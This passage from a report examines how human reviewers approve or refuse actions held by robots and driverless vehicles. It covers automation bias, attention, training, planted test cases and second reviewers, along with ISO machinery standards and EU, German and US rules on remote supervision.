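The table assumes that the reviewer stays equally careful however many false holds arrive, which is optimistic because people miss rare things more often than common ones. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools among other objects in a task modeled on baggage screening. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did.

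The share of unsafe actions in the last column of the table is also one in a hundred. If the reviewer missed 30 percent of these actions instead of 20 percent, 15 would go ahead instead of 10.

Reviewers can also learn that approval is nearly always the right answer and stop checking. Hospital prescribing software is a close parallel because it may interrupt a doctor's order with a safety warning that the doctor can override. A 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues), found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of these alerts. Many overrides were reasonable because the warning did not matter for that patient. But a doctor who has correctly dismissed 50 warnings in a row may dismiss the next one just as quickly.

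Neither study involved robots, but both suggest that a stricter gate can fail to stop more bad actions. In the earlier picking example, the stricter threshold held 18 bad picks instead of 12, but also 120 more good ones. If the extra false holds reduced the share of held bad picks that the crew chief caught from 90 to 60 percent, the crew chief would stop about 11 bad picks with either threshold, and the stricter one would only add work.

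### Relying too much on the robot

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result from this bias. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice from the machine. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not point it out.

A reviewer might approve a bad path because the robot proposed it. A reviewer might also check a parked truck but miss the cyclist behind it, because the robot asked only whether it could drive around the truck.

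The standard review of the subject, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), draws mainly on aviation, process control and similar tasks, many of them simulated. It found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention, and that automation bias occurs in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals.

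More recent experiments count how often people give up a correct judgment after seeing wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, recommends this measure because it separates automation bias from ordinary mistakes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. The rate of switching to a wrong answer on an AI's advice was 9.0 percent in one group and 3.9 percent in the other. These rates exclude errors of omission, which the study did not measure.

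*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no knowledge of the task or stake in it. All four studies that did not find the bias tested experts on work that resembled their real jobs, and the other studies of this kind also found much weaker evidence of it. Trained reviewers may therefore do better than the participants in many laboratory experiments, but Parasuraman and Manzey's findings give no reason to expect them to be immune.

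*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known demonstration with a robot. During a staged fire alarm, all 26 participants followed a guide robot, even though half had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. The participants had to act at once, under pressure, unlike a reviewer considering a robot that has already stopped.

Automation bias does not obviously explain the Austin case. The car had stopped and sent a query about whether it was facing a school bus with active signals, so a reviewer inclined to trust the car had some reason to suspect that it was. Over-reliance could still have contributed if the reviewer assumed the car would check the answer before moving. The companies' assurances could encourage that assumption, and a reviewer who believes the robot will reject bad advice has less reason to be careful.

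### Falling attention and lost skill

People quickly get worse at watching for rare events. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. The research grew out of wartime radar work, where operators had to spot faint signals on a screen.

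Like Mackworth's participants, the operator in the Tempe crash was supposed to watch continuously. Most reviewers of held actions only need to look when they receive a request, which removes much of the problem of staying attentive. Waymo's agents, for example, do not monitor cars between requests.

Falling attention matters more in two other situations. A reviewer who must keep watching after approving a maneuver is monitoring again, usually for something that will not happen. A reviewer who has waited a long time for a request may be slow to concentrate when one arrives, although Mackworth's experiment did not test this.

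A reviewer can also be attentive but out of practice. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial process control. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then rarely controls the process by hand and loses the skill, but still has to take over when something unusual goes wrong, which is when the work is hardest. Bainbridge's paper is an analysis, not an experiment, and doesn't measure how fast skills fade.

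The argument applies to robot fleets, because reviewers get fewer but harder requests as the robots learn. But a shared team of reviewers sees rare problems more often than the operator of a single plant does. A problem that each car meets once in ten years would come up about 300 times a year in a fleet of 3,000. The company can send enough of these cases to particular reviewers to keep them in practice, or replay recordings of the cases for the others.

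### What experience changes

In a simulator study by Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, experienced people intervened later and more effectively than beginners. The 27 participants watched a tracked robot explore four tunnels and could help once in each tunnel by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. Everyone saw the same recorded run until they stepped in, and the researchers then simulated what the robot would have done next.

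In each tunnel, the robot got stuck at a point the researchers had chosen. They set the reference time for stepping in at 10 seconds after it got stuck.

| | Novices | Intermediates | Experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| When they stepped in | Earliest | Later, closer to the reference time | Later, closer to the reference time |
| Area explored afterward, compared with the robot alone | No significant difference | Larger | Larger |
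| Confidence in their interventions (out of 10) | 7.0 | 4.2 | 6.8 |

Novices reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stopping near a wall. More experienced participants gave it time to free itself and placed better waypoints. Experts usually pointed the robot away from where it had failed. Novices and intermediates often pointed it in an unhelpful direction and, in one tunnel, sent it into a narrow passage. Some novices' interventions left the robot worse off than if they had done nothing.

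In one of the four tunnels, the robot did better alone than with human help. It had no serious trouble until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected that mistake. Many of the others had presumably interfered while the robot was doing well, much as a reviewer does when refusing a safe action.

A company shouldn't use reviewers' stated confidence to decide whom to trust. Novices were as confident as experts, even though the novices' interventions did not improve on the robot's own performance. However, the confidence ratings come from only 19 of the 27 participants.

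The other results also need some caution. Only five participants were experienced, and the researchers assigned people to groups after the study, by their self-reported experience. The statistical analysis also appears to treat each person's four attempts as coming from four different people, which would make the differences look more certain than they are.

The finding about timing matters less for review than for supervision, because a held robot itself chooses when to ask. The finding about waypoints applies more directly to review. If a novice's answer is no better than the robot's own choice, asking a novice takes time without improving the decision. Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help, so the people who most want to receive requests may be the least able to answer them well.

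### Training on cases where the robot is wrong

Training is the most common remedy in the companies' letters. Waymo trains its agents partly with recordings of real events and recertifies them every six months. May Mobility turns badly handled sessions into simulations for later practice.

Such training can teach a reviewer what a school bus's signals mean, but Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Training in which the machine makes mistakes has better support. In a simulated process control task, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008, *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*) found that participants who had experienced failures of the aid during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, although this did not remove the risk completely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise recommends training human overseers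 on cases where the system is known to be wrong.

Robot reviewers need to practice on plausible but unsafe plans as well as on difficult scenes where the plan is correct. A reviewer who has seen the robot propose a path through wet concrete is more likely to check the ground when reviewing later plans.

### Better questions and better views

The wording of a robot's question can lead the reviewer toward an answer. "The path is clear. Proceed?" encourages a yes, whereas the reviewer has to look at the scene to answer "Is anything in the marked path?" *Trusting the Tool* summarizes research showing that people rely less on a machine when they have to decide for themselves before seeing its recommendation. A robot could therefore show the scene first, record what the reviewer would do, and then reveal its own plan. This takes longer, so it suits a robot that is waiting somewhere safe.

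The question in Austin did not recommend an action, but it could have been clearer. The car could have sent separate questions about whether the vehicle was a school bus, whether its red lights were flashing and whether its stop arms were out, each with the options "yes", "no" and "cannot tell". Without "cannot tell", a reviewer has to guess when the picture is poor. Nobody has shown that separate questions would have changed the agent's answer, but they would at least have provided the car and the investigators with a record of what the agent believed.

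Raw camera images should help when the robot has misunderstood the scene. If the software has failed to detect a stop arm, a simplified map drawn from its detections will not show the reviewer one either. But more images are not always better, as the experiment with an added rear view showed. The most useful image is probably the one that shows what the reviewer was asked about, such as a close-up of the side of the bus.

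An explanation from the robot is a less reliable remedy. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. A reviewer can easily check "I stopped because of the red lights" if the lights are circled in the image. A paragraph about why a route is safe may only make a bad plan sound convincing.

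### Planted test cases

A company can test its reviewers by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into their work, without connecting the scenes to a live robot. Airport security similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. These tests measure how often reviewers approve unsafe actions, and they also mean that reviewers see unsafe cases more often.

The second benefit has some experimental support. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people stay alert to rare targets afterward. The experiments again used simulated baggage screening, not robot review.

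Planted cases also reveal wrong approvals far more efficiently than random audits, which Tesla uses to check its operators' decisions. In the example with 1,000 holds, the reviewer approves about 912 actions, of which 10 are unsafe. An audit of 100 random approvals would find one wrong approval on average and would have almost a one-in-three chance of finding none. Fifty planted unsafe cases would produce about ten wrong approvals, enough to estimate the reviewer's miss rate to within about 11 percentage points.

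The tests work only if reviewers cannot recognize them. They also take up reviewers' time, so a company should pause them when real requests are waiting. A reviewer who gets used to planted cases might dismiss a real danger as another test, so reviewers have to treat every case as real until they have answered it.

### Second reviewers

In theory, a second reviewer prevents most wrong approvals. If two people each miss 20 percent of unsafe actions, their mistakes are unrelated, and either can refuse an action, 4 percent of unsafe actions get through. That is 2 of the 50 unsafe actions instead of 10. But the number of safe actions refused rises from 48 to about 93, and every approval needs a second person's time.

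However, when people look at the same picture and answer the same question, their mistakes are correlated. Glare that hides the stop arm from one reviewer hides it from the other too. The second reviewer may also check less carefully because someone else has already looked, or may just agree with the first. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, which is a reason not to rely on the number of reviewers alone.

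The second reviewer should therefore answer without seeing the first answer, preferably from a different camera view. A second review is worth doing for a few dangerous kinds of action. In the earlier calculation, there was still a 5 percent chance that the bus's signals were on after one reviewer answered "No". A second "No" from a fully independent reviewer would reduce that chance to about 0.3 percent. If the two reviewers disagreed, the car would stay where it was.

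### Limits on load

Parasuraman and Manzey found that people monitor automation less well when they have several tasks, which supports giving a reviewer one request at a time. Time pressure may increase automation bias, but *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the evidence as mixed.

The companies' work schedules differ. According to their letters, May Mobility's agents take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, Tesla's operators typically spend 7.5 hours of a shift in their seats, and Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks. None of these companies says whether mistakes increase toward the end of a shift, so the letters don't show which schedule is safest. In the vigilance experiments, performance began to fall well before 75 minutes, but those participants watched continuously.

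Performance targets can also pressure reviewers to approve. Waymo measures its agents' handling time and correctness, and Motional measures how long its agents take to resolve a request. Approving the robot's plan is often the fastest way to finish, because a refusal may lead to another proposal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that throughput measures should not penalize people for overriding a system. For reviewers, that would mean the extra time spent on a refusal doesn't count against them.

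When agents make mistakes, Waymo also immediately decertifies them until they complete remedial training. This quickly stops an agent who has misunderstood a rule from handling more requests, but it could discourage agents from reporting errors that nobody else has noticed. Aurora says it investigates how an error happened and may change its tools or procedures as a result. That is more useful when the request itself caused the error, because retraining one agent would leave the next agent facing the same confusing question.

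Better gates change what reviewers see, which breaks and staffing limits do not. If a company could cut the 5,000 holds in the earlier table to 1,000 without losing any of the unsafe ones, its reviewers would have a fifth of the work, and one hold in 20 would be unsafe instead of one in 100.

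## What do safety standards and laws require of the reviewer?

In machine safety standards, human care ranks as the weakest kind of protection. ISO 12100, the basic international standard for designing safe machines, sets out three steps for reducing a risk, and designers have to take them in order. DGUV, the umbrella organization of Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains them in a guide to industrial robots:

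1. Remove the hazard through the design itself, or reduce it as far as possible. For example, leave more room around a spot where an arm could crush someone.
2. Protect people from the remaining hazards with guards and protective devices, such as an interlocked door or a light curtain that stops the arm when someone reaches through it.
3. Inform people about the risk that is left, through instructions, signs and warning signals.

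An earlier edition, ISO (2003), explains this order. Protection built into a machine is likely to keep working, but even well-designed safeguards can fail, and people may bypass them or not follow instructions. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, also ranks procedures and training among the least effective measures, although its technical manual says they are sometimes the best choice.

Human approval of a held action is most like the third step. The stop may be a safeguard, but what happens next depends on a person understanding a request and answering it correctly. An approval should therefore not be the last defense against an injury if a better design or a guard could prevent it.

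A parcel arm behind a fence meets this condition easily, because a crew chief's mistake usually harms only a parcel. A home robot carrying an unknown bottle to a bedroom has no fence. If the user misidentifies the bottle's contents, there may be nothing else to stop the delivery. A designer who followed ISO 12100 would first look for protection that still works after a wrong answer, such as a compartment that a child cannot open.

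The current edition of ISO 12100 dates from 2010. The October 2025 draft of its replacement, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), adds subclauses on remote control and remote software updates, and a reference to AI whose behavior changes as it learns. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety firm, reports that a negative vote at the end of 2025 delayed the revision. *Safety of machinery* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, lists a further draft that was open for comment until September 14, 2026.

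### How much a human decision counts

Functional safety standards set reliability targets for equipment that protects people. ISO 13849-1, the main one for machine controls, has five performance levels, from a to e. According to DGUV, robots normally need level d and a design in which no single fault disables the protection. Level d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation.

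These levels apply to sensors, wiring, logic and brakes, but not to the reviewer's judgment. An "approve" button and connection built to level d would reliably transmit the reviewer's approval even if it was wrong.

Safety engineers in the chemical industry commonly assume that a trained operator who receives a clear alarm and has enough time, often ten minutes or more, will fail to respond correctly about one time in ten. The reviewer in the earlier example with 1,000 holds failed one time in five. An automatic function at safety integrity level 2, which DGUV gives as the counterpart of level d, must fail on fewer than one demand in 100 when demands are rare. Few robot reviewers have ten minutes, and nobody has shown that they fail as rarely as one time in ten.

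Adding a reviewer to a gate also does not add a second layer of protection, because the reviewer never sees the actions the gate lets pass. Suppose a gate catches 90 percent of unsafe actions. If it rejects all of those, 10 percent get through. If it instead sends them to a reviewer who blocks 80 percent of them, 28 percent get through: the 10 percent the gate missed and the 18 percent the reviewer wrongly approved. Review therefore makes the gate less strict, but it may still be worthwhile because it lets through good actions that the gate would have rejected.

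A real second layer of protection works regardless of what the gate and the reviewer decide. If a separate protective device stopped the robot in 99 of 100 dangerous cases, and its failures were unrelated to those of the gate and the reviewer, it would cut the 28 percent to about 0.3 percent.

The gate usually doesn't count as a safety function either. DGUV explains that a robot's task program, which runs its production work, does not normally meet the requirements for safety functions, so robots need a separate protection system. A confidence threshold or a language model that checks commands would normally be part of the task program. The robot therefore needs a protective stop that works even when the gate and the reviewer are both wrong.

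### Stops and restarts for industrial robots

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers the robot, and Part 2, ISO (2025), covers the complete installation around it. Part 2 includes warehousing and logistics among industrial environments, so the standard applies to parcel arms. It excludes consumer products, service robots that the public can approach, and robots that lift people. For arms mounted on mobile platforms, it also excludes the hazards of the platform's movement.

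ISO 10218 distinguishes three kinds of stop. A hold for review works differently from all of them.

| Stop | What usually triggers it | How the robot restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A person presses the red button | Someone releases the button and then gives a separate start command |
| Protective stop | A door switch, light curtain or scanner detects a person | Automatically or after a manual reset, depending on the installation |
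| Normal stop | An operator or the control system pauses ordinary work | The operator or the control system starts it again |
| Hold for review | A gate or monitor doubts an action | A reviewer answers, and the robot checks that it can still act |

A hold is closest to a normal stop. IBF Solutions notes that ISO included the normal stop partly to discourage people from misusing the emergency stop. It also notes that a normal stop should be safe in itself and should not, for example, release the load by accident. This matters for an arm that holds a parcel by suction while it waits for the reviewer's answer.

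The type of stop determines whether the motors keep their power. In a category 0 stop, the power goes off immediately. In category 1, the robot brakes first and then loses power. In category 2, it brakes and keeps power. DGUV's guide, which follows the previous edition of ISO 10218, allows category 2 for a protective stop only if a safety function monitors whether the robot stays still. Universal Robots arms work this way when a light curtain or scanner stops them, and the installer can choose between an automatic restart and a manual reset.

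An automatic restart is acceptable only if the robot can verify that nobody is in danger. OSHA's manual describes a service worker who cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while a robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor correctly detected the beam and signaled that the robot could continue, even though the worker was still in danger, and the robot struck the worker.

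A remote reviewer can make the same mistake by approving the task without knowing who is near the robot, so the approval should release only the hold on the task, never a protective stop. Suppose a parcel arm holds because a box has burst, and a technician opens the cell door to clear it, which triggers a protective stop. If the crew chief, who sees only the parcels, then clicks on the next one, the arm must stay still until the technician has left, closed the door and reset the stop on site.

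The rules for manual resets support this separation. Under ISO 13849-1, a reset only allows the machine to accept a separate start command. The reset button must also be outside the danger zone, in a place where the person pressing it can check that nobody is inside. A reviewer looking at a close-up of a tote cannot check this.

ISO 10218 also has a rule called "single point of control". In the 2011 edition, it meant that while a worker controls the robot with a handheld device, no other source may start it moving. The 2025 edition still has a clause of that name, and it matters more when a person in another state can send commands to the same robot.

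OSHA lists pressure to resume work quickly as a hazard because people in a hurry may skip steps or fail to notice where others are standing. A crew chief with other robot arms waiting is under similar pressure but cannot look around the cell.

### What ISO 10218 leaves open

The final draft of ISO 10218-2 has a clause on local and remote control, and the published edition has one on what the instruction manual must cover about remote interventions. Neither part of ISO 10218 has a clause devoted to a remote person approving a held task, or a section on how many robots one reviewer may serve or how often the reviewer may be wrong. Companies have to work out from the general rules how long a robot may wait, what the reviewer must see and which stops an approval may release.

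Some evidence suggests that a well-designed hold is safer than the usual alternative. In the RECOLL project, which Fogliazza, Calegari and colleagues describe in *Handling change during operation*, researchers tracked people and a manufacturing robot in a shared workspace. The most dangerous situations they saw occurred during and after emergency states, most of which followed harmless interactions and so were in effect false holds.

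To recover, the robot could wait for a person to confirm that the problem was solved and then continue, or someone could reset the whole cell and restart the cycle. The results seemed to confirm that a full reset was more dangerous, partly because the robot might have stopped with a load where people could be. This favors a hold that preserves the state of the task. However, Fogliazza and colleagues do not give accident rates for the two methods, and the person who confirmed was an operator working with the robot, not a remote reviewer.

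### Robots in homes and public places

ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile servant robots that fetch things in the home. ISO has drafted a revision that extends it to service robots more generally. The 2014 edition treats incorrect autonomous decisions as a hazard and lets designers reduce the risk by making the decision more reliable or by limiting the harm a wrong decision can do.

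Asking the user can make the decision more reliable. But users at home have no training, may be children or ill, and may answer without looking. The order of measures in ISO 12100 therefore favors first limiting the harm, for example by making the robot move slowly and with little force, and then asking the user about any remaining risk. ISO 13482 sets general requirements for stops and user controls, but no minimum accuracy or response time for a user's answer to a robot's question.

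### What European law demands of the person

Three laws that apply in Germany deal with a person who oversees an autonomous machine. Two of them, the EU's AI Act and Machinery Regulation, also apply in the other member states.

| Law | What it covers | What the person can or must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems, including some that protect people from machines | Understand the system's limits, stay aware of over-reliance, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it | August 2027 for AI in machines under the 2024 text; the Commission proposed a delay to as late as August 2028 |
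| Machinery Regulation | Autonomous mobile machinery | Receive information and alerts, and stop, start or move the machine to safety | January 20, 2027 |
| German Road Traffic Act | Driverless vehicles in approved areas | Judge a maneuver the vehicle proposes, then release it or suggest another | Since 2021 |

### The AI Act

Article 14 puts the main duty on the developer, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The organization that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For a reviewer of held actions, authority means being able to refuse an action without asking a manager or losing pay for missing a speed target.

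The developer must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions do not prevent the bias, so a warning in a training course might appear to satisfy this duty without preventing the bias. A developer who wanted the duty to have an effect would test whether reviewers catch plausible but unsafe plans.

The Act requires separate confirmation by two people only when a system identifies someone remotely from a face or other biometric data, so it does not require this for a robot's held action, even if the action could kill someone.

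Many robots will fall outside Article 14. Under the 2024 text, AI in a machine is high-risk if the machine needs an independent conformity assessment and either the AI is a safety component or the machine itself is an AI system. A gate like SafeGate could qualify if a company sold it as protection for people. Software that only predicts which parcel an arm can lift probably would not. Article 14 does not apply directly to road vehicles, which have their own approval rules.

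In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules. As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind makers of AI for machines under either date in the table. Amendments may also change how the Act applies to machinery, which already has its own regulation.

### The Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027, according to the testing company Intertek (2025). The regulation replaces a 2006 directive and introduces a "supervisory function" for autonomous mobile machines, such as self-driving warehouse robots.

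The supervisory function lets a remote supervisor stop or start the machine, or move it to a safe position and into a safe state. It may allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through cameras, and the protective devices are working. The machine must also alert the supervisor to dangerous situations that need intervention. If the supervisory function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate.

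These limits make the function narrower than many forms of review described earlier. If a pallet blocks a warehouse robot, the supervisor could restart the robot or send it to a parking bay. Telling it to pass the pallet on the left and continue its delivery seems to go beyond this function, so the manufacturer might need to provide that as a separate control with its own safety measures. It is not yet clear how strictly authorities will apply these limits.

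A still image of the robot's path would probably not be enough, because the supervisor needs a full and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement. A company that wants one person to supervise many robots will have to provide this view of each robot when that person makes a decision about it.

The ban on operating without the supervisory function is a strict version of the rule that silence must not count as approval. It prevents robots from operating unsupervised, but a network failure could then stop every robot in a warehouse at once. The manufacturer must still ensure that they don't stop in front of emergency exits.

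ISO 10218 will not settle these questions for robot arms on wheeled bases. The European annex to Part 1 lists the requirements of the 2006 Machinery Directive that Part 1 covers, and marks the whole section on mobile machinery as "Not covered". The Machinery Regulation puts its requirements for the supervisory function in the corresponding section.

### Germany's technical supervisor

German law describes human review of held actions more directly than either EU law. Under German law, a driverless vehicle may not decide by itself to break a traffic rule. If it can continue only by breaking one, it must enter the minimal risk condition and contact a person called the technical supervisor.

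For example, suppose a delivery van blocks a narrow street, and the only way past is to cross a solid line. The process described by Shi and colleagues would then work like this:

1. The vehicle stops safely, alerts the supervisor and sends the information needed for a decision.
2. It proposes a maneuver, such as crossing the line to pass the van.
3. The supervisor judges the situation and either releases that maneuver or suggests another.
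4. The vehicle checks the maneuver and refuses it if it might put someone at risk.

The law allows the supervisor to release a maneuver only if the vehicle's data are good enough to judge it, so the supervisor has a legal reason to refuse when they are not. The supervisor must be a real person but does not have to watch the vehicle continuously. An ordinance from 2022 sets rules for qualifications and for delegating tasks to other staff.

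After a vehicle makes a minimal risk maneuver, the supervisor must also investigate and document what triggered it and whether it was necessary before the vehicle leaves the resulting state. The records could help a company find false holds. But if each investigation took five minutes, one supervisor could clear only 12 stops an hour, which would severely limit how many vehicles each supervisor could handle after an event like the San Francisco power cut.

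Since December 2025, Germany has also allowed remote driving on public roads, under a separate five-year ordinance. A technical supervisor is not a remote driver, because the vehicle still has to check and carry out every maneuver itself.

German law therefore requires both the supervisor and the vehicle to check the maneuver. As in the Austin school bus case, though, the vehicle may be unable to catch the supervisor's mistake. The Road Traffic Act also sets no numerical time limit for an answer.

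### Rules in the United States

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. In March 2026, Senator Markey's office asked NHTSA to investigate how driverless-vehicle companies use it. The office also announced a bill that would set standards for where reviewers work, how much latency is acceptable, what qualifications reviewers need and what companies must report.

States have moved faster, mostly because vehicles got in the way of emergency services. Besides the 30-second limit described earlier for answering calls from emergency officials, California has a 2024 law that gives companies two minutes to direct their vehicles away from an area that officials have marked electronically.

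Both time limits apply only to requests from officials. A company could answer every fire captain within 30 seconds and still leave a car's request for help waiting ten minutes for a reviewer. The limits do give a city a way to get a car moved if the car's request is stuck in a queue.

According to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026), new rules in Texas will require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets. These measures can make a company prepare for emergencies, but they are not a limit on how many cars a reviewer serves.

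Robots in American workplaces fall under general workplace safety law, which makes employers responsible for safety. OSHA's manual recommends involving workers in the risk assessment for each robot installation. The manual still relies on the 2012 US robot standard, so its guidance is an edition behind ISO 10218. It discusses restarts in detail, and its lessons apply to remote review, although it was not written for that.

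### The dispute over fixed limits

The senator's office objects that each company decides how much latency is dangerous. Fixed minimums would apply to every company and could be enforced before anyone is hurt. Another argument for them is that a company has a financial reason to hire fewer reviewers than the public would want, because it pays for the reviewers, while passengers on a blocked bus are delayed when there are too few.

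The companies mainly argue that the vehicle remains responsible for safety whatever the reviewer does. If their vehicles do ignore dangerous advice, as all seven companies told the senator, a slow or distant reviewer makes a trip longer but not more dangerous, and limits designed for remote driving would add cost without preventing crashes.

There is a good case against a strict latency limit for remote assistance, since the network causes little of the delay. A fixed number of cars per reviewer would be a poor rule because it ignores how often the cars send requests for help. A ban on overseas staff would not have prevented the wrong answer in Austin, which came from Michigan.

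But the Austin case is a counterexample to the companies' main argument, and the San Francisco power cut showed that a waiting vehicle can cause harm without hitting anything.

A limit on total response time would address that harm more directly. A regulator could, for example, require companies to respond within one minute to 95 percent of requests from cars blocking a traffic lane. The regulator would also have to count requests that a car cancels or nobody answers. Otherwise, a company could improve its figures by leaving them out.

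A deadline could push reviewers to approve actions they have not checked. California's 30-second rule carries less of this risk because answering the phone does not authorize a car to move. If a time limit applied to decisions that do authorize movement, reviewers would need to be tested for wrong approvals, for example with the planted cases described earlier, and be free to answer "cannot tell" without a penalty.

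The right number of seconds is hard to choose while companies keep their request rates and response times secret, so the reporting requirements in Markey's proposal would be useful even to people who oppose its other limits. Figures showing that cars rarely wait long and reviewers rarely approve unsafe actions would support the companies' case better than the companies' letters do.
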